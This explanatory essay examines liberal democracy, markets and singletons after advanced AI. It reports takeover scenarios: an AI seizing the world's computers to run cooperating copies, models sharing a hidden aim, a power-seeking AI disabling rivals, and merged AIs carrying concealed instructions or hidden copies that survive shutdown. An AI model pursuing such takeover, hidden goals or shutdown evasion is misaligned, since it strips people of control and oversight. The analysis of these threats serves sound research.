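A dictator could also tax pollution and break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib give five reasons to prefer democracy and concede that new technology may weaken one of them.

| Argument | How democracy helps | Their view of the far future |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Many voters together can judge better than one | Weaker, because individual forecasts will become very accurate |
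| **Public goods** | Leaders who need many supporters provide things that benefit everyone | About as strong as now |
| **Commitment** | The vote makes the promises of the rich credible | Uncertain, but perhaps more important |
| **Error correction** | Voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed | Stronger, because bad rulers could last much longer |
| **Pluralism** | Groups with different values can compromise | Perhaps stronger, because minds will differ more |

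The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion either on a flood barrier worth $500 to each of 10 million residents or on payments to the leader's supporters. A ruler who needs only 1,000 supporters can pay each of them $1 million, so he has no reason to build the barrier. An elected leader who needs 5 million voters could pay them only $200 each, so the barrier would win more support.

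The commitment argument comes from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite fears a revolt by the poor. Say a revolt would be worth $10 a year to each poor person, after allowing for the destruction and the risk of failure, and the rich offer $20 a year to prevent it. If the poor can threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, they expect the payments to stop in the other nine. The offer is then worth $2 a year on average, so they revolt. Elections solve this problem because the poor can keep voting for the payments when they can no longer threaten revolt.

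To correct errors, voters don't need to know which policy is best, only that things are going badly. But elections are slow. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects in the em era, it would double 48 times in a four-year term. Courts might not keep up either. On Forethought's podcast, the economist Sam Hammond discussed attacks that overwhelm courts and regulators, much as attackers overwhelm a website with traffic.

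### How close this comes to a singleton

Goldstein and Salib imagine a hierarchy of federations, the widest of which might do little more than keep the peace between planets. That federation would still be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense if it could defeat any challenger.

The liberal version is distinct because nobody at the top holds this power alone or permanently. Courts and legislatures can block the executive, and voters can replace it. Bostrom's definition allows such limits but does not require them, so a world dictatorship also qualifies as a singleton. A democratic singleton would survive the removal of a government because its constitutional order would remain in place, just as the United States survives elections.

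Goldstein and Salib would probably resist the label. They criticize a forecast by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in which AI lets a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power preserve its values indefinitely. They reply that no institution has ever been so dominant, and that elections, divided powers and individual rights help prevent one from becoming so. They see no reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create such an institution.

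This leaves a difficulty that they do not resolve. A federation might need to be a singleton to stop an arms race among its members or to tax growth everywhere, as Bostrom thinks may be necessary. If it could do both, it would have much of the dominance they distrust. Elections could then replace bad rulers, but if the elections failed, no outside power could help.

Goldstein and Salib may consider Bostrom's fear of harmful selection less urgent than he does. Carlsmith assumes that a good future needs people who care about good things, but Goldstein and Salib argue that markets raise welfare even when everyone in them is selfish. Their argument works if welfare means getting what one wants. They concede that it may not work if pleasure, art or friendship matters in itself, and these are among the things Bostrom fears competition will eliminate.

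### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that freedom and wealth are enough. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. They argue that even this might miss most of the value the future could have, because a civilization that filled the galaxy might contain billions of times more happiness. The utopia's people might also own digital minds that deserve better treatment, or give digital minds so many votes that human values disappear.

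Its people might not notice such a flaw. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year, many of them in rich democracies. This is also a gap in the error-correction argument, because the animals can't vote.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may come from multiplying many factors together, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If five factors each score 90 percent, their product is 59 percent. If four are perfect and the fifth scores 10 percent, the product is 10 percent. When each of the five is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, the product averages about 3 percent.

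This result depends on multiplying the five factors. If value were their average, the expected value would be 50 percent, and one failure could remove at most a fifth of the total. Scoring the factors at random also assumes that nobody is trying to reach a good outcome. Forethought's sequel, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), accepts that people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. For example, very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but airplanes are common because people design them to fly.

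MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. Such a society might have great wealth, a very low risk of catastrophe and debates in which better arguments tend to win. MacAskill rejects detailed plans for a perfect society, but he also thinks that solving urgent problems one by one is not enough, because it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

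Goldstein and Salib worry that the goal of viatopia could justify illiberal means. MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia requires an expected value of at least 50 percent of the best feasible outcome. In their example, a well-meaning group that tries to seize power has a 20 percent chance of reaching 50 percent, while liberal institutions would reach 45 percent for certain. Trying to seize power is worth only 10 percent on average, but it is the only option that could meet the formal definition.

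The example shows that the threshold would be a bad decision rule, but MacAskill probably does not intend it as one. *No Easy Eutopia* treats a rise from 10 to 20 percent as worth as much as a rise from 45 to 55, which would favor the liberal plan here. The answer would change if the group had a 95 percent chance of success, because seizing power would then be worth 47.5 percent. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely a small group is to use absolute power well, and history gives little reason to think this is likely.

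The long reflection, an older idea from MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, is one possible form of viatopia. Humanity would first make itself safe, then debate what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the stars. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths from centuries to a million years. Goldstein and Salib point out that even 3 percent annual growth makes an economy about 370 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to prepare for such changes in advance would have to stop growing, and perhaps ban AI development and space settlement. If reflection only means free debate, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries.

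A superintelligence might do all the reflecting in an hour. Society would then have to choose between obeying its conclusions and treating them as one more contribution to the debate. Goldstein and Salib prefer the second, although they doubt that the AI would persuade many people of strange conclusions.

Their objection to freezing the economy is strong, but an election cannot undo a permanent seizure of territory in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first waves of settlement to capture nearly all the resources that humanity will ever reach. Delaying only the settlement of other stars would leave plenty of room for growth around the Sun. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, also argues that longtermists should be liberals, but he accepts some restrictions on people alive today to protect the freedom of later generations, so his version of liberalism could allow such a delay.

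### Voters that anyone can copy

Goldstein and Salib expect markets to cope with AI participants much more easily than democracy will. An AI population that starts at 1,000 and doubles every month would outnumber 8 billion humans within two years. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, take over the labor force and leave humans a minority of the electorate.

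People could also copy digital minds to create voters who support their candidate. If it cost $10 to run one more copy until election day, a candidate who was 10 million votes behind could win for a little over $100 million. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post, had asked readers how democracy could survive this problem in a world of ems. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds that reliably support a cause.

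Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny votes to AIs that simply do what a particular human wants, since they would only duplicate that person's vote. It could also cap the AIs' share of all votes, limit their reproduction, or require new AIs to vary randomly in their politics. Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

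A cap on AIs' share of the vote protects humans less than it may seem to. If AIs hold 20 percent of the votes and all vote the same way, their side can win with just over 37.5 percent of the human vote. A cap would also leave an incentive to copy AIs, because whoever made the most would control most of the capped share. Giving each lineage one vote, as a reader suggested for ems, would help only if owners could not pass off slightly retrained copies as new lineages.

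Randomly varying new AIs' opinions is more promising, because people gain much less from creating voters whose opinions they cannot choose. But officials would have to check how people train their AIs. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor even privately owned computers, perhaps using AI inspectors that report any crime and then forget what they saw. In a federation, a member could still create voters to gain influence over the others. To prevent this, the higher levels of government would need either to carry out inspections everywhere or to give each member a fixed number of seats, as in the US Senate.

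Copying also threatens redistribution, as in Bostrom's example of the taxed em clan. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that rapid population growth could make claims on public payments "effectively insatiable". A budget that pays 8 billion people $50,000 a year each would pay 8 trillion people only $50 each. A basic income for everyone would therefore also need limits on copying. Whether such limits are fair depends partly on whether the AIs' wellbeing matters morally, which Goldstein and Salib leave open.

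### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Fair voting rules are useful only if the government obeys the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states now depend on citizens for tax revenue, security forces and the legal system, and that AI could reduce their dependence in all three areas. It compares a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and needs little from its people.

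*Position* (2026) concludes that governments should introduce a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It supports its comparison with oil states by wrongly claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments provide fairly well for their citizens but give them little political power, so the two countries are better examples of lost influence than of poverty.

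Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison to rentier states misuses the theory. According to the economist Hazem Beblawi, a rentier state relies mainly on payments from abroad, and only a small part of its population helps to earn them. If citizens own the AIs, the government still depends on those citizens for taxes, and they can threaten to stop production. If one company owns all the AIs, voters can elect a government that taxes it heavily or seizes it. Norway has great oil wealth and is still a democracy.

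This answers the argument about taxes better than the one about security forces. Owners cannot threaten to stop production if the government can send machines to take their AIs, but voters cannot seize a company whose AIs are stronger than the police. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still relies on human soldiers and officials.

In the flood barrier example, a ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials might need ten supporters instead of 1,000, and could pay each $100 million. In the Forethought interview, Goldstein and Salib acknowledged that AI could make autocracy more competitive in this way. Their paper offers two reasons for hope. Citizens might gain powerful weapons and so remain a threat to leaders, or AIs with their own goals might come into conflict with those leaders. But the weapons would make everyone less safe, and the AIs would offer no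 protection if developers had made them perfectly obedient to the ruler.

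## Whether goals and owners would stay plural

A market needs at least two owners who want different things. Goldstein and Salib expect the far future to be more varied than the present, with enhanced humans, brain emulations and AIs of many designs pursuing their own goals. But there would be no market if all these minds came to share one impartial goal, or if one owner acquired everything.

For now, billions of people, millions of companies and 193 states can have AIs work for them, and copies of one model can work for rival banks. The banks' interests stay separate only as long as the copies do what their users want. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* quotes a scenario by Toby Ord in which an AI exploits security flaws to take over most of the world's computers and run "millions or billions of cooperating copies" of itself. The computers would still have many legal owners, but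 they would all run one system with one goal. Something similar could happen less visibly if training gave every copy of a popular model the same hidden aim.

### Whether goals would multiply or converge

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue in the same chapter that specialization creates new goals. Each specialist pursues an instrumental goal, one that is useful for something else, and they see no reason why the specialist should not come to care about that goal for its own sake. Their example is parental love. Looking after children spread parents' genes, so natural selection favored it, but parents love their children without thinking about genes. An AI that keeps a company's accounts might likewise come to want perfect accounts even when they are not worth the trouble.

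Specialization could give AIs different goals, but nobody supervised evolution, while a company can see that its accounting AI spends $100 to find a $1 error, and can retrain it. Specialization should therefore create new goals mainly where owners cannot detect or correct the change. Even then, an AI with its own goals becomes a separate trader only if it can own something. Copies that learn different things may also keep the same goals. The bridge designer and courtroom specialist in Hanson's reply to Shulman would have different skills after 20 years, but they would want different things only if the work had changed their goals too.

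Values may also become more alike. Many countries have moved toward democracy and equal rights, and superintelligent advisers could correct the factual errors behind many moral disagreements. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would produce full agreement. The past trend may have depended on conditions that AI will end, such as an economy that needs human labor. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and they may agree mostly because they are still close to where they started. Two people who walk from the same spot in directions one degree apart are 17 centimeters apart after 10 meters, but 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Many people would also choose AI advisers that share their religion or politics, as politicians choose human advisers now.

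Trade might continue even if everyone agreed completely about what is good. Two people can agree that a house by the sea is the best place to live and still bid against each other for the only one on sale. Shared values make separate owners unnecessary only if the values are impartial, so that each person is equally happy for the other to have the house.

### How large a lead would be enough

One AI could also end up alone by disabling the others. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when this would happen. Their more exact answer differs from the natural first thought, which is that the first power-seeking AI will win if its power grows quickly compared with the lag before the second one appears.

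The attack time, *A*, is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables a rival without a defense. The defense time, *D*, is how long the rival needs to protect itself. The lag, *L*, is how much later the rival comes into existence. Each AI also needs a takeoff time, *T*, before it can start on either task. The leader can therefore strike at time *T* + *A*, and the rival is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if

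*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and a defense takes 3. The rival is ready 12 days before the attack and survives. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, with the defense still taking 3, the attack comes 57 days before the rival is ready. With a few days' uncertainty in these figures, the chance of a single winner in the model is about 0.3 percent in the first case and almost 100 percent in the second.

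The gap between today's developers gives some idea of *L*. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and *How far behind are open models?* puts it at eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public. The leader's nearest rival should be no further behind than the best open-weight models, although companies may have stronger unreleased models.

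A lag of a few months between the first AI and the second is long if an attack takes days. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, someone who expects a lag of months, and attack and defense times of days, gives a single winner a probability of at least 92 percent. But the simple model probably underestimates defense, because it counts defense time only from when the second AI exists. The second AI's developers could begin repairing their computers long before that.

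The takeoff time *T* cancels out of the formula, so the model implies that the speed of takeoff doesn't matter. Bostrom argued that it does, using the example of two projects that each need nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI mostly improves itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If one has a six-month lead, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the other reaches the self-improvement stage.

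The two accounts differ because the simple model assumes that a finished defense works against any attacker. If the outcome depends on relative power instead, as Bostrom assumes, the speed of growth matters a great deal. A leader four months ahead of its rival is 1.26 times as powerful if power doubles every year, but 16 times as powerful if it doubles every month. Bostrom's assumption seems more realistic for most kinds of conflict. The exception would be a defense that no amount of intelligence can break, which Miller hopes to get from mathematically proven software.

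Spending also affects whether attack is quicker than defense. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1 percent chance of fixing the flaw the attacker uses. If the defender can afford to find 99, the attacker's chance of success falls to 1 percent.

More rivals make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has an independent 80 percent chance against each, its chance of defeating five is 33 percent, and of defeating ten, 11 percent. The chances would not be independent if all ten ran the same flawed software. An AI that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself than to attack, and the prospect of sanctions after a failed attack may deter it from attacking at all.

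### Growing faster than everyone else combined

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), like Hanson's account of the em economy, starts from the idea that growth speeds up once an economy can build its own workers. Growth could then keep speeding up, although the essay notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. In the essay's simplest formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The table applies this formula to two economies that neither trade nor copy each other's technology, with the larger initially growing by 6 percent a year and the smaller by 4 percent.

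| | Start | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output of the larger economy** | 60 | 150 | 600 | 1,500 |
| **Output of the smaller economy** | 40 | 67 | 100 | 111 |
| **Larger economy's share** | 60% | 69% | 86% | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so it can hold only until growth reaches physical limits. A country would also need to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable gain relative to the rest of the world would raise the United States' share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

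The biggest obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is that other countries can copy its technology. American companies would earn a lot by selling their AIs' services abroad, but if those AIs showed German workers how to build advanced robots, Germany would have the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales and accept slower growth for a while. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might do so, or an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that far fewer secrets would leak once AIs held them instead of people. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a large enough head start could then outgrow all the others, unless other countries attacked it or refused to trade with it.

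Companies face a similar choice between selling their advances and keeping them to themselves. *Paths to singleton* points out that if developers earn the most by selling advances or renting out their AIs, anyone with money can keep up. A developer that gains more by using its advances for its own research may pull ahead, though diminishing returns could slow it down. For example, a single restaurant would not pay an expert to save half a cent per order, but a chain with thousands of branches might. A leading AI project may likewise stop once a smarter AI no longer pays for itself, which gives the others time to catch up. It would not have this reason to stop if improving AI remained the most profitable investment.

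To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would have to turn a temporary monopoly on the best AI into physical capital. Forethought puts the world's stock of factories, machines and other productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double it every month for nine months, to $512 trillion, before its rivals caught up in AI. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after human-level AI, and later called faster doubling more plausible. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene in the meantime. If they failed to stop the company, it would own more than half of the productive capital that everyone else depends on. A dominant country is a smaller threat to markets, because it could still have millions of private owners who trade with each other.

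Either kind of lead might be temporary, since growth would eventually slow and others could catch up. The leader could make the lead permanent by claiming the Sun's energy in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth.

### What distance does to central command

A power that spread beyond the solar system would find it much harder to stay in control. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so most orders would arrive too late to be useful. Distant colonies would also change over the generations. If each of 100 billion star systems had only a one in a million chance of breaking away, about 100,000 would.

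However, distance can produce independent powers only if colonists can leave. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a strong world government may ban interstellar colonies, because independent ones could ignore its limits on population growth or competition. A single group that escaped and kept expanding could defeat the ban's purpose.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how one set of rules could spread without a central command. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, which would remain more powerful than anyone in the new colony. The AI would enforce a short list of rules, such as respect for property and a ban on weapons that could destroy the universe. It would also let no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves. Even without a central command,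 this would probably count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, as his example of a universal moral code does.

If all the nightwatchmen had the same design, one flaw could endanger every colony. Using many designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. If 1,000 designs each had a 0.1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 63 percent. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only the narrow rules.

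Distance keeps owners separate, but it also makes trade between them difficult. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to run computations for a partner in the Andromeda galaxy, who promises to run others in return. If the partner cheats, the news takes over 2 million years to reach Earth. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check the partner's computers and enforce the contract on the spot, so a common authority might make such a market possible.

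### When different values leave nothing to trade

Separate owners with different values may still have no reason to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the difficult case, in which both sides have linear preferences and don't care when they get resources. Linear preferences mean that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to its owner as the last. Suppose A owns 60 star systems and B owns 40. A wants to fill as many as possible with temples, and B wants to do the same with concert halls. Any trade that gives one owner more systems leaves the other with fewer, so they keep the initial division.

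Patience matters because impatience creates opportunities to trade. If A valued the use of a star system next century at half as much as its use now, it could give B the use of 10 systems next century in return for 7 now. A would gain 2 by its own standards, and B, who is patient, would gain 3. If neither side cared about timing, they would have no reason to make this trade.

Few people have linear preferences today, since a second house is usually worth less to its owner than the first. But these preferences may become more important as people grow richer, because people who have satisfied their other wants will spend what is left on wants that have no limit. They could want more galaxies for selfish or generous reasons. Patient owners also tend to save more, so they may own a growing share of all wealth.

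Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument assumes a fixed stock of resources, whereas specialization and invention enlarge it. Suppose A and B each own the stars on their own side of the sky, and the expansion of the universe carries some of these stars out of reach every year. They send probes to these stars, and each probe needs one engine and one computer. In a year, A can make 12 engines or 4 computers, while B can make 4 engines or 12 computers. Working alone, each divides its time between the two and launches 3 probes a year. If A makes only engines, B makes only computers and they trade half their output, each launches 6.

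Both sides then reach stars they would otherwise have lost, so both gain even though they are perfectly patient. If no stars were moving out of reach, each side would eventually reach all of its own stars, and the trade would only save time, which neither side values.

Two owners can both gain from trading an invention even after every star has been claimed. Say A and B have 50 star systems each, and A discovers a method that gets 50 percent more out of each one. If A keeps the method secret, its systems are worth 75 to it and B's are worth 50 to B. If A sells the method to B for 10 systems, A's holdings are worth 90 and B's are worth 60. But A can sell B each invention only once, and B might make the same discovery itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse would therefore be right about a world where everything within reach had been claimed and nothing was left to invent. Goldstein and Salib answer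 that new ideas might never run out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that parties who want different kinds of resource can gain from trade even when the total stock is fixed. Suppose A values each habitable planet at 10 and each bright star at 1, while B values each planet at 1 and each star at 10. If each owns 10 planets and 10 stars, each values its holdings at 110. If A trades all its stars for all of B's planets, each values its new holdings at 200. Both gain even though they are patient, have linear preferences and have produced nothing. The zero-sum result therefore also requires the two sides to value different resources in the same proportions.

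One resource can serve two goals. If A wants wisdom, B wants bliss, and each has 50 units of resources, they can spend their units separately or pool all 100 to create minds that are both wise and blissful. If combining the goals loses 10 percent of each, both sides get the equivalent of 90 units instead of 50. Two religions that each want every temple to honor only their own god can't combine their goals this way, although their values are more alike. Parties with similar values can therefore have less room for trade than parties with very different ones.

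Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* applies a similar idea to large groups whose preferences are linear. In its example, each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a good that everyone likes. If a million equally rich people spend everything on the common good, each gets a million times as much of it as she could have bought alone, which by her own standards is a thousand times better than spending her money on simulations. As with the fishermen's filters, though, the group would need a way to enforce an agreement to do this.

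Owners with nothing to exchange can also benefit from agreeing not to fight. If A and B have equal chances of winning a war over 100 star systems, and the war would destroy 20 of them, each can expect 40 from fighting and 50 from an even split. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may each expect more from compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. The case is stronger if owners value additional wealth less as they grow richer. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler considers owners who gain as much from going from $100,000 to $200,000 as from $100 million to $200 million, and likewise for every other doubling of their wealth. Such owners would prefer an equal split to a 50% chance of everything, even if the war destroyed nothing. An agreement to split the star systems would keep A and B separate, but they might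 never trade again if they want the same resources and have nothing left to invent.

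## Whether AIs with different goals could merge

A and B could also stop being separate owners and build one AI to pursue both their goals. Dai expected this to use fewer resources than trading forever. The merger would work only if they could agree on what the joint AI should maximize, and if neither could cheat while they built it.

### The steps of a merger

People who later discussed the idea on LessWrong described a merger in four steps. Each step gives the parties a chance to cheat.

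| Step | How a party could cheat | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargain over the joint goal** | Exaggerate its strength, or stall while it grows stronger | A joint procedure for checking each side's claims |
| **Build the new AI where both can inspect it** | Slip in a flaw that favors its own goals | Both sides check the whole design |
| **Transfer assets gradually** | Hold back while the other side hands over its assets | Small installments that stop if either side cheats |
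| **Shut down the originals** | Keep a hidden copy running | The joint AI, by now the stronger party, searches for copies |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest something similar in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a third and give it power a little at a time, until it could carry out the deal on its own.

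Transferring resources to the joint AI in small portions limits what either side can gain by cheating. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of resources, and a merger would give each side the equivalent of 110. If both are supposed to transfer everything at once and A secretly sends nothing, A keeps its 100 and gets about half the benefit of B's 100, for a total of about 150. If they transfer one unit at a time, A gains only about half a unit before B notices and stops, and A forgoes the 10 units it would have gained by merging. Cheating becomes tempting again near the end, when A has received most of the benefit, but by then the joint AI controls nearly everything and can collect the rest.

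Installments do not protect against a flaw in the joint AI's design. If the joint AI had a hidden instruction to serve only A once it controlled most of the assets, it would behave perfectly until then. The winning entry in the disarmament software contest that Assadi describes had a flaw of this kind. The second step is therefore probably the most dangerous. A hidden copy of one of the original AIs would be a smaller problem because it would own nothing, though it might know of a weakness in the joint AI.

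### What the joint AI would maximize

The usual proposal is for the merged AI to maximize a weighted sum of the two AIs' utility functions, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂. This proposal rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies to an AI that serves several principals. If the principals agree on how likely every outcome is, a policy is Pareto efficient only if it maximizes such a sum with fixed weights.

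To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with A's expected score on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The AI can choose between two policies by tossing a weighted coin, so it can reach every point on the straight line between them. The possible points therefore form a shape with no dents. Efficient policies lie on its outer edge, where one score cannot rise unless the other falls. At any point on this edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

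Part of the edge may be straight, and then some weights leave several outcomes tied for best. If A and B each want as much as possible of one unit of energy, a joint AI that puts slightly more weight on A gives A all of it. With equal weights, it is indifferent between every possible division. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves. The parties could also toss a coin to decide whose goal gets more weight.

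A bigger problem arises when the parties disagree about facts. Suppose A thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, B thinks it is 0.2, and each wants all of the one unit available. They could split the unit evenly, or they could agree that A gets all of it if it rains and B gets all of it if it doesn't.

| | A's expected amount, by A's beliefs | B's expected amount, by B's beliefs | Score for an AI that averages beliefs and utilities |
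|---|---|---|---|
| **Split evenly** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **To A if it rains, otherwise to B** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both parties prefer the second plan. An AI that averages their beliefs puts the chance of rain at 0.5. If it also averages their utilities, it gives both plans the same score, because the two amounts always add up to one. So it might choose the even split, although both of its makers would rather bet. Dai proposed averaging both beliefs and utilities in this way in a note at the end of his 2008 message.

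Besides leaving the AI indifferent, fixed weights can make it reject a bet that both parties prefer. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. But a robot that gives each of them between a third and two thirds of the weight always cuts the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. With more unequal weights, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can match the bet.

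In Critch's solution, the joint AI must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well a decision serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the AI then observes. In the rain example, both parties start with a weight of 0.5. If it rains, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A now has 80 percent of the total weight, so A gets the unit.

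The merged AI therefore contains something like a bet between its makers. The makers still trade with each other, but only at the beginning, when they choose the rule the AI will follow. After that, the AI settles each bet without negotiating.

Small disagreements can have large effects over time. Suppose A thinks some daily event has a 55 percent chance of happening, B thinks it has a 50 percent chance, and it happens on 550 of the next 1,000 days. B's share of the weight falls from 50 percent to about 0.7 percent. The joint AI would then serve A almost exclusively, although B accepted the arrangement expecting to gain from it. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the principals still uphold it after the bets are settled. The original AIs cannot back out if they have shut down, but if they worked for a shipping company and a hospital group, both organizations would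 still exist, and the loser might try to take its assets back.

These bets disappear if the parties agree about the facts, as two superintelligences might after sharing all their evidence. Fixed weights would then be enough. But a party with valuable information may want something in return for sharing it. Critch suggests the other party could give up some of its weight.

Agreeing on the facts first can also prevent good deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while both are uncertain. For example, two mining companies might agree to share whatever either finds, but a company that has already found gold has no reason to sign. Some mergers may likewise be possible only before the parties know which of them will be stronger.

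### Goals that nobody has written down

All this mathematics assumes that each AI has a utility function, but today's AI models have no explicit one. Their behavior comes from billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read a list of scored outcomes from those numbers.

Defenders of merging reply that AIs would not need to write their goals as formulas. Two AIs could each find the parts of their own network that rank outcomes, then train a new network on a weighted average of the rankings. If only some AIs had goals that were easy to separate out in this way, those AIs could merge and might outcompete the rest.

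This is possible, but it assumes that the ranking parts exist, that they can be separated from everything else the network does, and that the parties understand them well enough to bargain over the weights. Companies can merge without utility functions because their shareholders mostly want money, so they only have to agree on how many shares of the new company each side gets. AIs that work for companies could use the same method, but then the owners would be the ones merging, under laws that courts already enforce.

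### Weights and threats

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which weights to choose. As Critch points out, an AI that serves only one party is also Pareto efficient. Each party will insist on at least what it could get without a deal, which gives each a reason to reduce what the other could get without one.

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and each would end up with 40 if they failed to agree. If they split the remaining 20 evenly, each gets 50. Now A spends 5 units on a weapon that would leave B with only 10 if the talks failed. A would still have 40 without a deal, so they split the remaining 50 evenly, and A gets 65 while B gets 35. After subtracting the 5 units spent on the weapon, A has 60, 10 more than before. If B builds the same weapon, they are back to an even split and each has wasted 5.

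One reply is that sufficiently capable AIs could work out how an arms race would end and choose the weights accordingly, without building the weapons. This would save both of them the 5 units, but it would still reward whichever party was better at causing destruction. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate what it could have done.

Secret weapons make a merger harder to negotiate, because a party that reveals one may lose its advantage. The other side could promise a larger share if a sealed inspection confirmed the claim, much as Hanson's negotiating spurs could confirm a secret without revealing it. But even requesting an inspection would reveal some information.

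An AI could instead refuse to reward any threat the other side made only to get a better deal. If everyone knew this, no one would have a reason to make such threats. But they are hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining, in which each side may walk away. Critch lists both exaggerated fallbacks and extortion among the problems his theorem leaves open.

### Trust without a third party

If two rivals controlled the whole world between them, no third party could check that both kept their word. They could get around this by building a joint AI that each side can inspect, but each would need to be very confident in what it found. For example, if a merger would turn a party's 100 units into 110 with an honest AI and into nothing with a dishonest one, the party should agree only if it is at least 91 percent sure that the AI is honest.

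Agents that could read each other's code might not need a joint AI. Game theorists study this possibility with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to inform on the other. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each serves two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Each suspect serves a year less by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve three years instead of the two they would have served if both had stayed silent.

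Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot for games between programs that can read each other's code. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that the two programs will cooperate, even though the reasoning looks circular because each one's choice depends on the other's. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof must therefore exist, and both programs find it.

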